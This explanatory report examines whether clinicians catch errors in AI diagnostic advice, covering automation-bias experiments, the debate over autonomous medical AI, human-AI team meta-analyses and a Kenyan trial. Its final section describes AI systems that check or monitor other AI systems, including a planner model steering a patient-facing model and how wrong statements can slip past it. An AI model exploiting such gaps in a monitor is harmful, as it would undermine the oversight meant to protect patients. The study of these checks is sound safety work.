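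Participants classified 81% of the recordings correctly in the first block and 58% in the last. Every AI answer in the last block was wrong, so rejecting them all would have given a score of 100%. Participants accepted 42% of these wrong answers, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

Half of the participants answered before they saw the AI's answer. The accuracy of these first answers did not fall significantly over the four blocks, so the recordings had not become harder. Their final answers did get worse, so some participants must have changed a correct answer to an incorrect one after seeing the AI's. This is stronger evidence of harm than the Pakistani trial could provide, because it compares physicians with their own unaided performance. Answering first did not improve accuracy overall.

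Half of the AI's 40 answers were wrong, but few participants noticed that it had become less reliable. After the experiment, 6 of the 48 mentioned this without prompting. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed it getting worse.

Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that those who answered first remembered the 96% accuracy figure and assumed they were wrong when they disagreed with the AI. That would be sensible if the AI really were 96% accurate. These participants lost confidence in their own first answers sooner than they lost trust in the AI, although their first answers were as accurate as before. Average trust in the AI fell only slightly, from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. A hospital needs a good test result before it can buy a tool responsibly, but that result may make the tool's later failures harder to notice.

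In the first block, the AI was right 90% of the time, so participants who always copied it would have scored 90%. The average score was 81%, so participants must have also made the opposite error and rejected some correct advice.

### Outcomes that contradict the AI

Clinicians can also learn from what happens to their patients. If an AI predicts that a drug will work for one kind of patient but not another, and both kinds recover equally often, an attentive doctor should eventually notice. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments. The experiments concern treatment, not diagnosis, but an AI that sorts patients into the wrong groups makes much the same kind of mistake as one that misdiagnoses them.

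In the first experiment, 105 doctors each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug, meaning likely to benefit, and the other half as less sensitive. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

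The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled as likely to benefit and to 56% of the others. That is about 10 fewer treatments among the 30 patients with the unfavourable label. The drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, so about five fewer of those patients recovered because of the label. Afterwards the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100. The correct answer was 50 for both groups, but they rated it 69.5 for the patients with the favourable label and 51 for the others.

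In the second experiment, with 118 other doctors, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors still gave it to 78% of the patients with the favourable label and 37% of the rest. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct rating was zero.

Part of the reason is that the doctors' treatment choices limited what they could learn. In the second experiment, a typical doctor treated 23 or 24 of the 30 patients with the favourable label. To discover that the drug was useless for these patients, the doctor had to compare the treated patients' recovery rate with that of the six or seven left untreated, who were too few for a good comparison. By chance alone, about one in four doctors with six untreated patients would see half or fewer of them recover, which would make a useless drug look helpful. Combining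 patients with either label would have given a much better comparison, with about 34 treated and 26 untreated. The doctors did not need any untreated patients to check the AI's labels, because treated patients recovered equally often whichever label they had.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the AI may have been reasonable. The doctors had no prior knowledge of the disease, and nobody had told them whether the system had passed any tests. Most doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. But these reasons are a better excuse for the treatment decisions than for the ratings, which the doctors gave after seeing all 60 results.

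The AI seems to have caused only part of the error. In the second experiment, doctors rated a useless drug 47 out of 100 even for patients the AI had labelled unlikely to benefit. Their ratings were about 20 points higher when the label was favourable. People often overrate an ineffective treatment when most patients get better anyway. A group of doctors who saw no labels would have shown how much of the error came from this tendency.

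### Who is most easily misled?

An experiment published by Dratsch and colleagues in 2023, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes in detail, suggests that inexperienced clinicians are more likely to accept wrong AI advice. In the experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

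| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the three groups of radiologists did about equally well, so a hospital that looked only at those cases could not tell which of its radiologists could work without the AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced group got more than twice as many cases right as the inexperienced group, but still fewer than half.

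Experience does not always protect against wrong advice, however. It made no difference to the results in the heart-sound study, and the doctors in the first of the two drug experiments had worked for 13 years on average. One possible explanation is that people need experience of the specific task. A senior radiologist has read thousands of mammograms and can see when a rating looks wrong. Nobody has experience of an invented disease, and an anaesthetist with 20 years in the job may not have classified many recorded heart murmurs.

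Clinicians also don't seem to know when the AI has misled them. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when a support tool suggested the right answer and 40.0% when it suggested the wrong one. They felt somewhat more confident with the tool switched on, although the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058). Their confidence did not depend on whether the tool was right, so a hospital could not find the errors by asking clinicians to flag the cases they felt unsure about.

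### Why explanations have not solved the problem

Jabbour and colleagues reported in JAMA in 2023 that explanations did not help clinicians when the AI was wrong, even though explanations are meant to let doctors check the AI's reasons.

AI explanations can make diagnoses less accurate. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomised 111 medical students to see correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none. The students had not yet begun their clinical training, as the editorial *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* notes. Misleading explanations significantly reduced diagnostic accuracy compared with no explanation, and correct ones did not significantly improve it. The group without explanations shows that the misled students had not simply missed out on good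 advice, a possibility the standard experiment leaves open because it has no such group.

An explanation helps a reader reject a wrong diagnosis only if the reader can recognise something in it as false or irrelevant, and a student who doesn't know the subject well has little to check it against. Researchers quoted in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* found that people deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view, and that seeing a language model's explanation first made even physicians particularly deferential.

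Some evidence also favours explanations. In *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, radiologists received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possibilities, or a step-by-step account of the reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the advice. The radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate.

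These results need not conflict, because the effect of explanations on overall accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose explanations persuade doctors to accept the AI's advice more often, making them 10 percentage points more accurate when the advice is correct and 10 points less accurate when it is wrong. If the AI is right 80% of the time, explanations raise overall accuracy by 6 points (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10). If it is right half the time, they make no difference to overall accuracy. In both cases, doctors catch fewer of the AI's errors. A hospital might therefore turn explanations on to get the best average result, but might have reason to turn them off if it relies on its doctors as a safety check.

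### Is this automation bias or just bad information?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) object in NEJM AI that these trials may not show automation bias or anything else specific to AI, because wrong information misleads people whatever its source. Junior doctors would probably also miss a clot in the lung more often if a senior colleague told them the patient had pneumonia.

The objection applies directly to the Pakistani trial, which compared correct and incorrect advice from ChatGPT, so any difference between the two groups could come from the wrong content alone. The drug experiments provide some indirect support for the objection. Vinas and colleagues based them on their earlier study, in which members of the public saw the same kind of false labels without any emphasis on AI and made the same mistakes. But this is only weak evidence, because the two studies had different participants.

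A better test would give three groups of doctors the same cases. The first group would get wrong advice labelled as coming from an AI, the second would get identical advice labelled as a note from an experienced colleague, and the third would get no advice. Suppose the third group diagnoses 80% of cases correctly and the first only 55%. If the second group also scores 55%, doctors are misled as easily by a colleague as by an AI, and "automation bias" is the wrong name for the effect. If the second group scores 70%, bad advice in general accounts for 10 of the 25 points lost, and believing it came from an AI accounts for the other 15. If the second group scores below 55%, doctors are more sceptical of AI than of each other.

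Such a trial would need about 350 diagnoses made with wrong AI advice in each group to distinguish 60% accuracy from 70% (with 80% power at the 5% significance level). If each doctor made three of these diagnoses, each group would need nearly 120 doctors, compared with 22 in the Pakistani trial. In practice, each group would need more, because answers from the same doctor tend to be similar.

Automation bias concerns both how doctors search and what they conclude, so researchers should record how much doctors search as well as how accurate their diagnoses are. They could log how often a participant replays a heart sound, how long a radiologist spends on an image, or whether a physician opens a reference source. Searching less when the advice comes from an AI than when it comes from a colleague would be direct evidence of automation bias. If doctors search just as hard and still reach the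 wrong answer, the advice has changed how they interpret what they see.

The objection matters for choosing a remedy, because teaching doctors about the weaknesses of language models will not help much if they struggle with wrong advice of any kind. It matters much less for whether clinicians' review protects patients, since a reviewer who would have believed a colleague's mistake just as readily still lets the AI's mistake through. Hospitals can also do more about an AI's advice than about a colleague's. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, which also describes physicians failing to filter out inaccurate advice, points out that nobody can regulate what physicians tell one another, but designers can change how an AI presents its advice and how uncertain it appears.

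### From the experiment to the clinic

The experiments also differ from ordinary practice, though not every difference makes the results look worse than they should. Most obviously, the AI advice in the experiments contained more errors. Half of the recommendations given to the flawed-advice group in Pakistan contained errors, as did half of the AI's answers in the heart-sound study and about a quarter of the suggestions in the mammogram study. A hospital would not knowingly use a diagnostic tool that inaccurate, but a trial with realistic error rates would need far more cases.

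A high error rate could bias the result in either direction. It gives participants more chances to become suspicious, so clinicians who review a very accurate AI may catch an even smaller share of its errors. Most participants in the heart-sound study failed to notice a problem even though the AI was wrong half the time, which is not encouraging. On the other hand, Schlicker and colleagues suspect that a string of wrong answers might make physicians doubt their own judgement. A single isolated error would not have that effect.

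Real error rates also depend on what one counts. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a study in which Asgari and colleagues examined 12,999 sentences of clinical notes written by language models under 18 experimental set-ups. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences and judged 44% of those serious, meaning that they could affect diagnosis or management. At these rates, if a note has 50 sentences and errors occur independently, about half of all notes contain a hallucination and more than a quarter contain a serious one. A clinician who reviews such notes all day therefore meets errors about as often as the participants in some of these experiments, although each error is a false sentence within a long text rather than a wrong diagnosis at the top of the page.

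Vignettes make the reviewer's job both easier and harder. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case and no patients waiting. In a clinic they might have much less time and might be interrupted, but they would also have the patient in front of them. A doctor told that a heart sounds normal can see that the patient is breathless, measure their blood pressure or order an ultrasound of the heart. The participants in the heart-sound study had only the recording, the pictures of it, and the patient's age group and sex.

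Many of the participants were also junior. Of the 48 people classed as physicians in the heart-sound study, 18 were final-year medical students, and the explanation trial used only students. These results probably overstate how often senior specialists accept wrong advice in their own field, but they may fairly reflect hospitals at night, when junior doctors do much of the work. The drug experiments had more experienced participants, but Vinas and colleagues recruited them through an online survey platform and relied on their word that they were doctors.

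These studies mostly used older AI models or advice that the researchers made up. The advice in the heart-sound and drug experiments was invented, and the Pakistani trial used GPT-4o. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025), the protocol for a follow-up trial of ways to prompt physicians to be more careful, already mentions ChatGPT-5.1. Newer models should make fewer mistakes, but there is no reason to assume that clinicians will catch a larger share of those that remain. They could catch a smaller share if better models mainly stop making obvious mistakes.

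None of these experiments followed real patients. The harm from an accepted error depends partly on whether anything later corrects it. If a radiologist wrongly accepts an AI's suspicion of breast cancer, a biopsy will usually show that there is no cancer. But if the radiologist accepts the AI's incorrect finding that a mammogram is clear, the patient may not be tested again until the next screening, perhaps two years later.

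## Does adding a clinician make the AI's diagnoses better or worse?

A clinician who misses most of an AI's errors can still make its diagnoses more accurate, as long as the review corrects more errors than it creates. This happens when *e* × *r* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *a*, where *e* is the AI's error rate, *r* is the share of its errors that the clinician corrects, and *a* is the share of its correct diagnoses that the clinician wrongly changes. The table shows the results for 1,000 cases when *r* is 40% and *a* is 2%.

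| AI error rate | Wrong before review | Corrected | Spoiled | Wrong after review | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 18 | 78 | +2.2 points |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 19 | 49 | +0.1 points |
| 2% | 20 | 8 | about 20 | about 32 | −1.2 points |
| 0.5% | 5 | 2 | about 20 | about 23 | −1.8 points |

The clinician is equally good in every row. Review becomes harmful only because a better AI leaves fewer errors to catch and more correct answers that the clinician might change to wrong ones. Review breaks even when the AI's error rate is *a* / (*a* + *r*), or 4.8% here. If the clinician wrongly changed only 0.5% of the correct answers, the break-even rate would fall to 1.2%, so a reviewer who rarely overrules the AI wrongly stays useful for much longer as the AI improves.

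Review can lower accuracy and still help patients, because some errors do far more harm than others. In the 2% row, review corrects 8 errors and creates about 20. If the 8 are missed heart attacks and the 20 are unnecessary blood tests, the review is well worth having. It helps patients overall if the errors it corrects are on average more than about two and a half times as harmful as the ones it creates. In the 10% row, review improves accuracy but would still hurt patients overall if the errors it created were on average more than 2.2 times as harmful as those it corrected.

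### The argument that review will make AI worse

In the August 2026 JAMA essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that medicine is close to the point where a clinician's review starts to do harm. They argue that language models already match or outperform physicians at taking a history, listing the possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen, because AI is improving quickly while physicians who rely on it may lose skill. They also claim that once AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it is better than the two together, so a human correcting the AI will probably make its results worse.

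Most of the evidence in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) compares AI with physicians who work without it. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302 cases. On 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system was right about four times as often as physicians and spent 19.1% less on tests, but those physicians could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In one trial with real patients, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under physicians' usual care.

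These results support the claim that AI can beat physicians at some tasks, but a physician who reviews the AI's work could still be more accurate than the AI alone. Suppose an AI diagnoses 900 of 1,000 patients correctly, and a clinician working alone would get 800 right. The clinician reviews the AI's diagnoses and changes 60 of them, correcting 40 wrong ones and making 20 right ones wrong. Accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, even though the clinician is less accurate than the AI. The benefit of review depends on whether clinicians know when to overrule the AI.

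Emanuel and his co-authors also point to chess, where computers playing alone had overtaken the best human-computer teams by 2017. The comparison is imperfect because a chess program has complete information about the board, while a diagnostic AI has only what someone has told it or entered in the record.

The essay acknowledges that most of the evidence comes from simulated examinations, that some recent studies still found physicians equal to or better than AI, particularly in cases with atypical features, and that language models remain unpredictable under adversarial testing. It also makes an exception for radiology, where it holds that humans and AI work best together because AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists (epocrates, *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?*, 2026). It predicts that autonomous AI will be ready for "some, maybe many" medical workflows by 2030.

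Two of the four authors could profit if regulators allowed AI to treat patients without a supervising clinician. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. These financial interests are a good reason to check the argument against studies by other researchers, though they don't make it wrong.

### What experiments on human-AI teams found

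The essay supports its claim about teams mainly with a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well humans and the AI did alone and together. To compare different tasks, the meta-analysis used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by how widely the scores vary. A *g* of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

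| Which experiments | Team compared with the better of the two alone | Team compared with humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | +0.64 |
| Humans better than the AI | +0.46 | |
| AI better than humans | −0.54 | +0.74 |

Most of the dispute is about the last row, where the AI was better than the humans. Its advice helped them a lot, but they still did worse than the AI alone. So a hospital that has to put a doctor on every case would get more accurate diagnoses by giving the doctor the AI. If the hospital were free to use the AI alone, adding a doctor would make its diagnoses less accurate.

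Two experiments in the meta-analysis illustrate this. Participants either spotted fake hotel reviews or identified birds in photographs, with help from an AI that was right 73% of the time. On the hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, which was worse than the AI alone. On the birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with help. Since the AI was equally accurate in both tasks, the difference came from the people. To reach 90%, the bird group must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. The hotel group must have rejected at least 5.5% of the AI's right answers, and more if they corrected any of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task than the AI are also better at judging when to trust it.

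The meta-analysis fits the essay's claim, but it is not strong evidence about doctors. According to Medical Economics, at least 20 of the 106 experiments were medical, so most may have little to do with diagnosis. The results also varied enormously between experiments, and the latest was published in mid-2023, when research on language models in medicine had barely begun. However, in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that software updates as new studies appear, human-AI teams still did worse than the better of humans or AI alone (*g* = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

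Two reviews focus on medicine. Emanuel and his co-authors cite one from 2025, a review of 52 clinical studies, which found that physician-AI teams did not outperform AI alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* attributes this review to Liu and colleagues and adds that AI generally improved clinicians' performance. In Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, the physician Rajiva Gupta gives figures from an analysis of 52 studies, apparently the same one. Clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians without it, but fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician and the AI working separately.

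The second review, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), is easy to confuse with the first. It included only ten peer-reviewed studies, all about language models, and mainly compared clinicians who had a model with clinicians who did not. Only two of the studies measured diagnostic accuracy in a way that could be pooled. Clinicians with a model were 1.59 times as likely to be right, but the confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, so we can't tell whether the model helped. On combined scores for diagnosis and management, the model added about 5 points. Wang and colleagues also report that teams did not consistently outperform AI alone in the studies that tested both. Their review is compatible with the essay but adds little support.

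The best-known trial behind the essay is now mostly of historical interest. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians an hour to work on up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as the usual reference sources. Their median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76%, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, according to epocrates, so the physicians hardly benefited from access to a model that scored much higher than they did.

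But this was not really a test of review, because the physicians could consult a chatbot but were not given GPT-4's finished diagnosis to approve or correct. A doctor who asks a vague question, or stops asking once the answer seems obvious, never sees the output that scored 92%. The commentary *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) points out that many participants in such studies had never used an advanced language model. Later trials did find that access helped physicians. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 trial in which GPT-4 improved physicians' decisions about patient care, and a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first or the second opinion. The physicians did not clearly outperform the AI working alone in either trial.

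Emanuel and his co-authors are selective in rejecting evidence from old models. According to epocrates, they dismiss a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of those studies used older versions of ChatGPT. That objection is fair, but it also applies to Goh's trial, which used GPT-4 in 2023, and to the 106 experiments, which are older still. Newer models probably make fewer errors, which would favour the essay's conclusion if clinicians kept reviewing exactly as before, but the old experiments can't show whether they would.

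Some researchers have found that humans and AI diagnose best together. analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study in which mixed groups of clinicians and AI systems were the most accurate because the two made different kinds of mistakes, so one could often correct for the other. The study used only written cases, and pooling several opinions differs from having one tired doctor sign off a report. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a survey of 140 studies, also found that most reported benefits from teamwork. But most of those studies measured success on a single short task, and a team can beat clinicians alone while still doing worse than the AI alone.

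### How good is AI on its own?

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (2026), a *Nature* paper by Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, makes the strongest recent claim for AI alone. It describes MIRA, an agent that works inside a simulated hospital record system, where it questions a simulated patient, orders tests, reads the results, prescribes drugs and decides on admission. According to Hindustan Times, MIRA correctly diagnosed 87.8% of 311 cases and physicians 78.1%, a difference of about 30 cases.

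The cases came from real hospital records, but they were easier than those an emergency department ordinarily sees. In the journal's peer review file for *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents*, the three referees of the first draft noted that every patient had one of eight conditions, such as appendicitis, pneumonia or a clot in the lung. The researchers had removed patients whose diagnosis was unclear, and everyone included had been ill enough to need admission. The test therefore could not show whether MIRA would recognise that a patient with stomach pain had nothing seriously wrong.

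The referees also objected to the comparison with physicians. Only six took part, of whom four were still in specialist training and none was a board-certified emergency physician. They had to work through a computer interface and question a language model that played the patient from the notes in the record. In the first draft, the scoring of prescriptions heavily favoured the AI. The agent matched 94.6% of the patients' existing medicines and the physicians only 5.1%, but physicians got no credit for writing "continue home meds", which is normal practice. Ferber and colleagues may have dealt with some of these objections before publication.

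The study had no group in which physicians reviewed MIRA's diagnoses, so it cannot show whether review would have raised or lowered the system's 87.8% accuracy. MIRA was wrong in the other 12.2% of cases, which leaves many errors for a reviewer to find. If a physician corrected 40% of those errors and changed 2% of the right diagnoses to wrong ones, accuracy would rise by about 3 points. At the same correction rate, review would lower accuracy if the physician changed more than about 5.6% of the right diagnoses to wrong ones. In an announcement by EKFZ for Digital Health, Jakob Kather, the paper's corresponding author, compares such agents to an aircraft's autopilot, which can relieve professionals of routine tasks. He does not present the system as a replacement for doctors.

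### A trial in which the AI checked the clinicians

Evidence from real care is better for the opposite arrangement, in which a clinician sees the patient and an AI looks for mistakes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi between April and July 2025. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and see patients on their own, provide most of the care there. The researchers randomly assigned 103 of them to work with or without AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to read the officer's notes during the visit. It shows green if all seems well, yellow for a minor concern and red for a serious one.

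The tool sometimes caught important problems. In WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a clinical officer describes a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate, so she listened to his chest and heard a murmur. A specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

An independent panel of doctors graded the notes from 2,000 visits. Officers who had the AI were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis (adjusted odds ratio 1.74, 95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36) and an appropriate treatment plan (1.71). But the panel could judge only what the officers wrote down, and AI prompts may improve notes more than they improve care. Rates of new high blood pressure and malnutrition diagnoses and of antibiotic prescribing for fever did not differ significantly between the groups.

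Patients in the AI group did not clearly do better. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, including death and unresolved symptoms, which occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower in the AI group. The confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so neither a useful benefit nor a small harm can be ruled out. WEMU describes the adjusted result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which could mislead readers because the raw rate was slightly higher with the AI.

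The two results probably disagree because the AI and control groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 585 patients in the control group and only 90 in the AI group, while another had 24 in the control group and 329 in the AI group. If patients at some clinics were sicker or slower to recover, the raw totals would partly reflect where people went for treatment. Failures were also rare, and Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, estimates that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

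In this trial, a second check by an AI improved recorded diagnoses but had no measurable effect on how patients fared. The trial did not test Emanuel's claim, because no patients received care from the AI alone.

### Rejecting good advice

The Kenyan trial also recorded what clinicians did when the AI disagreed with them. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the AI's advice to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918. The clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered their response unjustified in 716 cases, at least 634 of which involved good advice. The main problem was under-reliance, since very little of the advice would have been dangerous to follow.

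An earlier study at the same clinics, OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), points in the same direction. Across 39,849 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI made the underlying model and helped run the study. Sofi reports in *Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges* that clinicians at first ignored more than 35% of the critical warnings. Reviewers thought two patients' deaths might have been prevented if someone had followed the alerts, and in one case the clinician had ignored several red ones. Managers then had to coach staff and track ignored warnings.

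Algorithm aversion is one possible reason for ignoring good advice. Emanuel and his co-authors cite research that found it in about 75% of studies on the subject, and found it strongest among highly trained experts, the people hospitals want as reviewers. But clinicians can also ignore alerts for other reasons. An officer in Nairobi may have agreed that a test was a good idea but known that the patient could not pay for it, or may have been in a hurry.

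The same clinician can show both automation bias and algorithm aversion. People often decide whether to follow advice by how sure they feel of their own answer, which is a poor guide to whether the AI is right. A cardiologist might dismiss a correct warning about a patient's heart because she trusts her own judgement, then accept a wrong reading of a skin lesion because she knows too little about skin to question it. As a group, the physicians in the heart-sound experiment made both errors.

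In the break-even condition, automation bias lowers *r* and algorithm aversion raises *a*. A reviewer can have both a low *r* and a high *a*. For example, if the AI is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, a reviewer who changes 10% of its outputs at random will, on average, correct at most 10 of the 100 errors and spoil 90 of the 900 right answers. A manager who saw only the 10% change rate might think the check was working perfectly, because it matches the AI's error rate.

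Warning clinicians to be more sceptical can also backfire. Suppose training raises the share of the AI's errors they correct from 40% to 60%, but also raises the share of its right answers they change to wrong ones from 2% to 4%. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, review prevents a net 24 errors per 1,000 cases after the training, barely more than the 22 before. If the AI is wrong in only 2% of cases, review adds about 27 errors per 1,000 cases after the training, up from about 12 before. Clinicians need to get better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, which general distrust does not teach them.

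### How doctors and their organisations have replied

Physicians reacted angrily to the essay. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, rejected its conclusion and insisted that physicians have to be in the loop. He doubts that performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine, and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. The association's new framework, written with the Digital Medicine Society, lists human connection, clinical judgement and responsible use of technology among the physician's lasting duties. The American College of Physicians had taken a similar position before the essay appeared, saying that AI "should be limited to a supportive role in clinical decision-making".

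These are reasons to involve a doctor in a patient's care, but they do not show whether a doctor's review makes the AI's diagnoses more accurate.

Not all physicians rejected the essay. Prasad, a doctor and commentator, thinks its central claim is entirely possible. In 2024, Robert Wachter and two colleagues warned against relying on clinicians' vigilance. He still expects the best care to come from physicians who use AI, and AI-only care to be medicine's "economy class". The two views are compatible, because a reviewer may be poor at catching errors but still contribute by examining the patient and gathering the facts.

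In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, criticizes the essay for relying on measures of process, such as whether a doctor or an AI orders the right tests or follows a guideline. Decades of work on health care quality have shown that better scores on such measures do not always mean better care. He cites the Kenyan trial, where the recorded diagnoses improved but treatment failures did not. He wants studies of real patients that compare AI alone, clinicians alone and the two together before anyone replaces clinicians.

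Ranji's standard is fair, but it applies to clinician review as well. If better diagnoses on paper are not enough to justify letting AI work alone, the belief that a doctor's review protects patients is not enough to justify requiring it. Emanuel told Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) that refusing to accept a wider role for AI delays decisions about how to use it and pay for it. A trial to settle the dispute would have to leave some patients without a clinician's review, which current rules on liability and payment make difficult. In primary care, it would also need a very large number of patients. Bad outcomes were so rare in the Kenyan trial that even 9,000 patients were too few to detect a modest difference. Counting correct diagnoses instead would require far fewer patients, but Ranji distrusts that kind of measure.

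## How do AI systems check one another, and how well does it work?

If clinicians miss many of an AI's errors, a hospital could have a second AI look for them. In *AI-to-AI checking*, one AI system reviews, scores or blocks the output of another. Like a clinician, an AI checker helps only if it corrects more errors than it creates. This depends on *r*, the share of errors it removes, and *a*, the share of correct outputs it spoils. Most of the studies below compare overall scores with and without the checker rather than measuring *r* and *a*.

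Developers arrange the check in four main ways.

| Arrangement | What the checker receives | What it returns | What happens on disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader or filter | A finished answer, often with the patient's record | A score, or pass or fail | The software blocks the answer, asks for a new one or alerts a person |
| Monitor | A conversation as it happens | Instructions for what to ask or do next | The model talking to the patient changes course |
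| Panel | The case and the other members' opinions | Objections and revised opinions | The members discuss it again, vote or leave the choice to a final model |
| Tiers | The case and the opinions of the tier below | A risk level, with reasons | The case moves up a tier, and sometimes to a person |

### A second model that grades or blocks

In the simplest arrangement, one model writes an answer and another checks it before anyone acts on it. For example, a model drafts a discharge letter that lists 50 mg of warfarin, a blood thinner, when the patient takes 5 mg. The checker receives the draft, the medication list and an instruction to look for contradictions. It returns "fail" with a reason, and the software withholds the letter, sends it back to the first model to be rewritten or passes it to a clinician. The hospital or developer decides how strict the checker is. A stricter one catches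 more wrong doses but also flags more correct letters.

Bokov and colleagues cite a 2025 study that added a verification step between a model's preliminary and final diagnoses. Accuracy rose moderately, though the gain varied by model, and several kinds of reasoning error became less common.

### A monitor beside the conversation

If a checker had to approve each reply in a live consultation, the patient would have to wait. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* explains that careful reasoning takes time, but pauses erode patients' trust. Google's video systems therefore let one model talk while another reasons in the background.

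*Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's version, AI co-clinician. Its *Talker* sees and hears the patient and replies at once. Its *Clinical Planner* follows the conversation, keeps track of the symptoms, possible diagnoses and open questions, and compares them with clinical protocols. It then sends the Talker instructions. For a patient with back pain, it might tell the Talker to ask about fever and injected drug use, which could point to an infection.

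In *AI co-clinician*, Karthikesalingam, Natarajan and Kohli (2026) present the Planner as a safeguard that verifies that the Talker, which speaks to the patient, stays "within safe clinical boundaries". But the Planner works by steering what the Talker does next, so a wrong statement may reach the patient before the Planner responds. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) describes a later Google system in which the Talker combines notes from a planning agent and a perception agent and then composes the reply, so the supervised model still chooses the words.

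Shah and colleagues tested AI co-clinician with ten resident doctors, who played patients in 20 scripted cases. The residents held 120 video consultations, 30 each with the full system, the system without its Planner, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime and primary care physicians. The full system scored higher than the version without the Planner in every domain. The largest gains were in taking a history, clinical reasoning, physical examination and detecting red flags (signs of a possible emergency).

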